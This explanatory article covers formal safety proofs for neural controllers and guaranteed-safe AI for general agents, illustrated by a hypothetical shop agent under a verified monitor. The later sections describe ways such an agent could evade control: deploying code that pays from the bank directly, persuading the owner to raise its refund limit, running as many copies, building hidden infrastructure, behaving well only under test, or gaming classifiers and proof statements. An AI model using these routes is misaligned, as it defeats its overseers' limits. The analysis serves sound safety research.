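The physical model is a standard equation from pharmacology. A dose D, given t time units ago, contributes the concentration

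`C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))`

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it, and V the blood volume. The contribution rises to a peak and then falls. In the example kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and L = 30, and the device gives a dose every 2 time units. Each dose peaks after about 0.25 time units, when it contributes about 0.0415D.

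The network must keep the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose from exceeding L. At a concentration of 20, for example, the network may give a dose of at most about 240. Marabou cannot calculate with exponentials, so the specification replaces them with decimal bounds, such as 0.4149 and 0.4150 for the first exponential at the peak. Rocq proves these bounds with an interval arithmetic library.

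The safety proof is an induction over the doses:

1. Until a new dose takes effect, the concentration is at most L by the induction hypothesis.
2. After that, every older dose is past its peak, because the interval between doses is longer than the time to the peak. The older doses together therefore contribute no more than they did when the device gave the new one.
3. The new dose never contributes more than its peak.
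4. The condition on the network puts the sum of these two amounts at or below L.

If the concentration is 20 and the new dose is 200, the total can never exceed 28.3 before the next dose.

The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines. Daggitt and colleagues showed that a network can satisfy the specification by training one with Vehicle, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and verifying it with Marabou. They believe theirs is the first proof in a general-purpose prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time. The Rocq proof works for any distinct positive rates, but Marabou has to recheck the network for a patient with different rates.

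The theorem does not prove that the treatment works, since a network that never gave the drug would also keep the concentration below the limit. It also assumes that the device has the correct rates for the patient and measures the concentration exactly.

The published files show how much care is still needed to connect the tools. At a concentration of exactly 30, the only safe dose is zero. Marabou's limitations with strict inequalities forced a change to the specification, and the Rocq file as printed requires every dose to be positive, and below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. These conditions alone would allow the concentration to exceed 30 by about 0.00004. The excess is medically irrelevant, but it contradicts the theorem's assumption unless the device rounds such doses down to zero. The paper's sample command for Marabou also swaps kₐ and kₑ, which would make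 the calculated peak of each dose 22% too low. To guard against such a mismatch between the tools, Vehicle stores the parameter values with Marabou's result and exports the stored values to Rocq.

The combined proofs still depend on Vehicle's compiler and Marabou being correct. The compiler has been proved to preserve a specification's meaning only on paper, and that proof assumes that Vehicle's type-checker is correct. The cruise control and aircraft proofs cannot yet use Vehicle. They need conditions with squared terms, which Vehicle can express, but Daggitt and colleagues report that verifiers for such conditions, including N³V, don't yet support version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which Vehicle requires.

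### Certificates that a simpler program can check

A counterexample found by a verifier is easy to check by running the network on that input. When the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it can output a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Marabou produces such certificates.

Desmartin and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

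```
v₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)
v₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y  = 2v₂ − v₁
```

Marabou checks whether y can be 4 or more by splitting the problem according to whether the second ReLU is off or on. If it is off, then v₂ = 0. Since v₁ ≥ 0 and y ≥ 4, the quantity 2v₂ − v₁ − y is at most −4, but the last equation requires it to be 0. If the ReLU is on, v₂ is at most 1, so the same quantity is at most −2, again a contradiction. The certificate records the split and, for each case, the multipliers that combine the equations into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. The checker only multiplies, adds and confirms that the cases cover every possibility, so it needs none of Marabou's search methods.

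Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic and can prove theorems about programs written in it. They proved that the checker applies Farkas' lemma correctly, that splitting a ReLU into two cases covers every possibility, and that each of Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds is valid. They had not yet combined these results into a proof that the whole checker is correct. On 90 queries about a small navigation robot, the new checker took 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the original.

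In 2026 Daggitt and colleagues still listed importing certificates as future work. Isabelle/HOL is well prepared for this because Vehicle's Isabelle/HOL file states the network's property as an assumption, which a checked certificate could replace with a proof. Such certificates would remove the need to trust Marabou, but they still describe a network that computes with real numbers.

### Networks that compute with limited precision

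Rounding can make a proved envelope useless. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can only stand still or drive towards a wall. In real arithmetic, the robot is safe if it never covers more than the remaining distance in one control cycle. Suppose the wall is 0.1 units away, a cycle lasts one time unit and the velocity may be off by 0.25. Even if the controller chooses a velocity of zero, the robot may move forward by 0.25 and hit the wall. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because a small error in every cycle can keep moving the robot forward. A safe envelope must let the robot reverse, in this case at a speed of at least 0.15.

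They describe the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent then adds errors within fixed limits. An envelope is robust if the controller can always choose an action that stays safe whatever errors the opponent adds. Their method has three steps:

1. Check that the envelope is robust, using a condition in real arithmetic.
2. Use N³V to prove that the network's action stays inside the envelope for every state in the invariant and every error within the limits.
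3. Use Daisy, a tool that bounds rounding errors, to generate code whose output differs from the exact network's by no more than the limit in step 2.

The code uses fixed-point numbers, which are integers read with a decimal point in a set position. The guarantee holds for unlimited time, and the same method can cover errors in sensors and motors.

The first step exposed a flaw in the cruise control envelope from the earlier work on VerSAILLE. That envelope relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, so any error could make it unsafe. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert proved a revised envelope and then verified four networks:

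| Network | Verification without errors | Verification with errors | Code generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 1.0 min | 1.0 min | 2.0 h |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h |

The last three networks choose from a fixed list of actions, so near the boundary between two choices even a tiny error can change the decision. The change is harmless if both actions are safe there, so the second step checks that they are.

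Daisy can also save bits by giving each variable only the precision it needs. For a simple formula that steers the robot, this reduced the word length from 32 bits to at most 17 and the running time from 68 processor cycles to 30. For the networks, it saved only 2% to 6% of the bits and hardly changed the running time.

Other recent work on limited precision has different aims. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) improves performance by switching a controller between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic while it runs, using proved bounds on the rounding error. This cut running time by an average of 26.5% compared with using 32 bits throughout, but it doesn't prove that the machine avoids unsafe states. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) keeps a network's internal values away from the range where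 they would overflow, to complement proofs about the finished code.

### Which stages each method covers

| Stage | VeriPhy | Vehicle with Rocq | Fixed-point method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics, for unlimited time | proved in KeYmaera X | proved in Rocq | proved in KeYmaera X |
| The network's decisions | checked one at a time while the machine runs | proved in advance by Marabou | proved in advance by N³V |
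| Computer arithmetic | proved for the monitors and fallback | not covered | bounded by Daisy for the network |
| Machine code | proved for the sandbox | not covered | generated by unverified tools |
| Actual motion | checked by the plant monitor | not covered | not covered |

Vehicle and the fixed-point method prove that the network's own decisions are safe. VeriPhy proves nothing about the network itself, and Teuber, Lohar and Beckert describe its result as a guarantee "around, not of, the controller". Vehicle also lets engineers model the physics with all of Rocq's mathematics, whereas VeriPhy accepts only models that KeYmaera X can express.

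VeriPhy covers the later stages that Vehicle leaves out, from machine-word arithmetic to the compiled program. A plant monitor like VeriPhy's could also detect if a patient's kidneys began to fail and cleared the drug from the blood more slowly than the dosing proof assumes.

The methods are compatible because VeriPhy's sandbox accepts any controller. Engineers could run a verified fixed-point network inside it, and the controller monitor should then never reject a decision. If the monitor did reject one, the likely cause would be a fault in a sensor or in one of the unverified tools that produced the network's code. The fallback would still keep that decision from reaching the motors.

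## Extending the method to general learning agents

A few numbers describe the state of a corridor robot, a car or an aircraft, and a collision is a condition on those numbers. An AI agent that writes software, spends money or talks to people has no such compact description. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless propose to make such agents safe in much the same way. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

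- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model

The corridor robot already has a world model (its plant model), a specification (d ≥ 0) and a verifier (KeYmaera X). For general agents, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates the range of possible outcomes. They want the specification to express how much risk a society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. They do not require a proof that harm never occurs, and also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of harm.

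Their main argument is that testing cannot provide this assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. (This overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the test.) Other drivers may also behave more aggressively once they are used to the car, and a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. A proof about a control envelope avoids this last problem because it covers every controller, including one that is trying to cause a crash.

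### The British research programme

Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, which backs its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA intended this to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verifiable "gatekeepers", which play roughly the same role as VeriPhy's sandbox.

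The plan changed because AI improved faster than expected. Dalrymple says in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million for that work went to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects with £22 million. One aim of these projects is to contain AI agents. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

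These decisions leave the method without the larger demonstration that ARIA had planned, though they are not evidence that it fails on physical systems. The first-round projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their processes, but these models are still some way from a verified controller. Ammann's thesis still includes cyber-physical systems as a later goal. Each system would have a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour.

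### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate to about 40%.

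Dickson also writes that no engineered system in the physical world has the kind of formal guarantee advocates hope for. VeriPhy's robot is a partial counterexample, since its proof extends to machine code but depends on conditions about its sensors and motion. Dickson is right if a guarantee must be unconditional. The practical value of a conditional guarantee depends on whether anyone can state and check its conditions, as Bohrer and colleagues did for the robot.

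His argument about complexity concerns machines that synthesise DNA. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body of about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A reply posted with the essay calls this a straw man, because the actual proposal was a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This property is much easier to prove, but it gives no protection against a harmful sequence missing from the list of pathogens.

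Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replies in the LessWrong discussion of the essay that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they need not verify arbitrary ones. He adds that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. Other participants dispute whether that theory can predict even how water freezes without relying on experiments. This dispute matters little for proofs like those in dL. The corridor robot's designers, for example, measured its braking distance and added a margin instead of deriving the distance from particle physics. A plant model needs bounds that are true and still leave the machine free to do something useful. Such bounds exist for brakes, but it is not known whether they exist for the effects of a virus, a program or a conversation.

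### A shop's agent as a hybrid program

Suppose a small online shop gives an AI agent the power to refund orders, replace the shop's software and answer customers. Its state consists of the order records, the total R refunded since midnight, the software now running and the mailbox. The plant is whatever happens between two of the agent's actions: customers order and complain, other companies' servers respond, and disks fail. For one day, with a refund limit L, a model might look like this:

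```
refund  ≡  m := *; ?(m > 0 ∧ R + m ≤ L); R := R + m
deploy  ≡  c := *; ?(c comes with a valid proof); software := c
reply   ≡  text := *; ?( ... ); send text
wait    ≡  ?true
agent   ≡  refund ∪ deploy ∪ reply ∪ wait
world   ≡  orders := *; mailbox := *
```

The whole system is `(agent; world)*`. (The notation is loose. Variables in dL hold real numbers, so a real proof about software or text would need another logic.)

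The refund line is as sound as anything in the corridor model. If L is £500 and R is £460, the monitor accepts a refund of £40 and rejects one of £50. No other line changes R, so R ≤ L is a loop invariant whatever the agent does. The deploy line requires the agent to supply a proof with each new program, for instance a proof that the program never deletes an order. A small trusted checker examines the proof. Omohundro calls this use of untrusted AI "a hugely important pattern". The fallback is to wait or to restore the previous software.

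The reply line has no test, because nobody knows what to write there.

### Harm as a formula over measured quantities

A robot collides with something only when the distance between them reaches zero, so designers can use one measurable quantity for walls, boxes and people without listing everything the robot might hit. Harm done through software has no such common quantity. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagines a program that sends only ordinary, permitted requests to a stranger's server, but whose sequence of requests happens to trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL database. To exclude this, a specification would have to describe every way the rest of the internet can break. The same participant expects it to become feasible to prove that a program does what its owner intends, even under attack. Such a proof would not rule out the harm to the stranger, because that harm depends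 on a second program that the prover has never received.

Messages to people are harder still. Suppose a customer asks whether a lamp is suitable for a bathroom. The shop could require every sentence of the reply to match its product database, but the agent could still praise the waterproof switch without mentioning that the socket is not waterproof. Dickson similarly points out that genuine photographs can mislead when shown out of context. The shop could instead allow only replies from an approved list, which would be safe but would leave the agent little to do. It could also train a classifier to recognise misleading replies. This turns the problem into one of perception, and engineers can estimate the classifier's error rate only for replies like those in their data. An agent rewarded for sales would tend to find the misleading replies that the classifier misses.

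Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise. They point to theoretical definitions of both and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. Ammann's thesis mentions limits on the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For the lamp, that comparison requires a model of what the customer would have done without a reply.

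The premise can hold for part of an agent's work. Money paid out, records deleted and files sent to outside addresses can be measured, and a limit on each prevents some serious harm. But R includes refunds to fraudsters as well as to cheated customers, so proving R ≤ L shows only that bad refunds cost at most £500 a day.

### A faithful world model, or timely warning of its failure

The corridor robot's model is crude, but its errors grow at a limited rate and usually show up in the next reading, while the robot still has room to stop.

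Parts of a software agent's world can be modeled much more accurately than any road. A processor's instruction set has an exact definition, and a program behaves the same way every time it receives the same inputs in the same state. But a single command can delete every order between two checks, and another company can change its server overnight without notice. ModelPlex's prediction monitor requires a limit δ on how fast reality can depart from the model, and software has no equivalent limit.

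Designers can create such a limit artificially. If the shop holds every refund for 24 hours and keeps deleted records for a week, the damage from a wrong model is reversible at first, and the monitor has more time to detect it. These delays serve the same purpose as a braking distance, but they also slow down the agent, which the shop bought for its speed.

People create a different problem, because they respond to the agent. Suppose 2% of customers in the shop's data ask for refunds, and the agent learns to accept any complaint about an item under £20 without a photograph. Once customers notice, complaints about £19 items multiply, and the model is no longer accurate because the agent acted on it. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers of powerful AI to assume that such shifts will occur. Ammann's programme also plans runtime monitoring that compares observations with the mathematical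 model, as ModelPlex does. A monitor would detect the rise in complaints, which the shop already counts, but could not detect a slow loss of trust among customers who never write to the shop.

### A safe fallback in every state

A robot that stops in an empty corridor stays safe without doing anything more. The shop's agent can often wait in the same way, but its own actions can leave it without a safe fallback. Suppose it deploys software that stores addresses in a new format, and discovers forty orders later that the software charges some customers twice. The old software cannot read those orders, so restoring it would lose them, but keeping the new software running would cause more double charges.

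For software, the test on `deploy` can require a proof that the previous version can read everything the new version writes. Every deployment can then be reversed, much as the cruise control envelope lets the car speed up only if it still has enough distance to brake. Database programmers already use a similar idea when they group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

An agent in a conversation has fewer such remedies. It cannot unsend a message, and silence can be dangerous if a customer has asked how to switch off an overheating heater. The obvious fallback is a human colleague, who must be available and respond quickly enough. If the agent writes 10,000 replies a day and the monitor rejects 1% of them, somebody has to deal with 100 cases, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each.

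### Every consequential action through the monitor

In VeriPhy's robot, commands reach the motors only through the sandbox, provided that the untrusted controller cannot write to the sandbox's memory. The robot also cannot build a second robot, but an agent that deploys software can do something very similar. Suppose the monitor approves the deployment of a new program containing a function that sends payments directly to the shop's bank. If £5,000 then leaves the account through that function, R still stands at £460. The theorem about R is still true, but it no longer limits what the shop can lose.

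The shop can close this gap by giving the bank password only to the monitor, so that every program has to request payments through it. The premise then depends on isolation between programs, which engineers can verify. Ammann recounts that systems built on seL4, an operating system kernel with a correctness proof, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in an American defence programme, and that one of these systems was a helicopter with people on board.

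No software boundary covers what people do after reading a message. If the agent persuades the shop's owner to raise L to £50,000, each later refund passes the monitor. A rule against discussing the limit would need the same test on `reply` that is already missing. One participant in the LessWrong discussion worries that a far more capable agent could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, beyond any verified hardware. Omohundro agrees that this problem is potentially huge and says that his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. For such agents, the premise depends on political agreement and inspection at least as much as on proof.

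Dickson raises the related problem that the machine in use may not be the one the proof covers. A customer chatting with the shop's agent cannot tell whether the verified monitor is running. Vehicle's stored fingerprint protects an engineer from using the wrong network file, but it cannot show an outsider that the verified system is running. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems and suggests cryptographic proofs and secure hardware as starting points.

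### From one cycle to unlimited time

The induction behind JSC and VeriPhy is valid for any agent, but it is hard to find an invariant that includes everything that affects what happens next. For the car, the current distance and relative speed are enough, because its future does not depend on how it reached them. A customer's next decision may depend on every earlier message and how the customer interpreted it, and the shop can store only the messages.

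Small permitted effects can also add up in quantities that the invariant omits. A limit of £500 a day allows £182,500 a year. Twenty copies of the agent, each with its own R, could refund £10,000 in a day while every theorem still holds. Adding a yearly total or a total shared across copies easily fixes these problems, but somebody has to think of them first.

Error probabilities also accumulate. If the shop accepts a 1% chance per year that a seriously misleading reply gets through, and splits that chance equally over 10,000 replies a day, each reply can have an error probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. To establish such a rate by calibration, as researchers do for object detectors, the shop would need hundreds of millions of reliably labeled replies. Feng and colleagues' train avoids this problem because each inferred bound adds to the total error probability only once, whereas the shop's classifier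 would add to it with every message.

### What AI-written proofs change

The deploy line would have been impractical for most organizations a few years ago, because proofs about software took experts years. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to make these proofs vastly cheaper and considered writing proof scripts one of the best uses for language models.

The evidence since then supports him. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

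The libraries all belong to a Google project that tests software on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of the project's test programs each exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They are a great advance on testing, which covers only a sample of those inputs. But they don't establish that a library's output is correct, so a library that decodes pictures could still return the wrong picture.

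Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but doubted whether it would help with models, specifications and data before it was too late. The evidence on the second point is mixed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several studies of formal models and statements written by AI. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and received essentially the textbook version of the algorithm behind it. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. In another study, an agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. The prover accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

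One of their examples shows how a false claim can get a valid proof. Researchers gave an AI system the incorrect step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 45. The system translated it into a formal statement in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement is true only because it applies to no case. The corridor model without its stop branch has the same defect. Dalrymple argues in his interview that a proof checker's verdict is much harder to game than a set of tests. That is right when someone else has fixed the statement, but an agent rewarded for proving a statement it wrote itself has a reason to choose a weak one.

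People therefore still have to read the statements, and the amount of reading varies widely. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, however long its proof. For a full cryptographic protocol, Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that a reviewer may have to check a thousand lines of definitions, and most of the human work in the company's experiment went into the definitions. Ammann expects the same shift throughout her programme, with trust depending more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce.

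For the shop, the test on `deploy` becomes practical when proofs take less work. Proofs can also show that the old software reads the new format and that no program reaches the bank except through the monitor. These results would strengthen the premises about fallbacks and monitored actions wherever the agent deals only with software. The induction over cycles already took little work, and an AI system can look for invariants much as GPT-5 did for KeYmaera X. Making proofs easier does little to support the premises that a formula captures the harm and that the model describes the customers and other companies' servers. It also doesn't stop the agent from persuading the owner to raise the limit.
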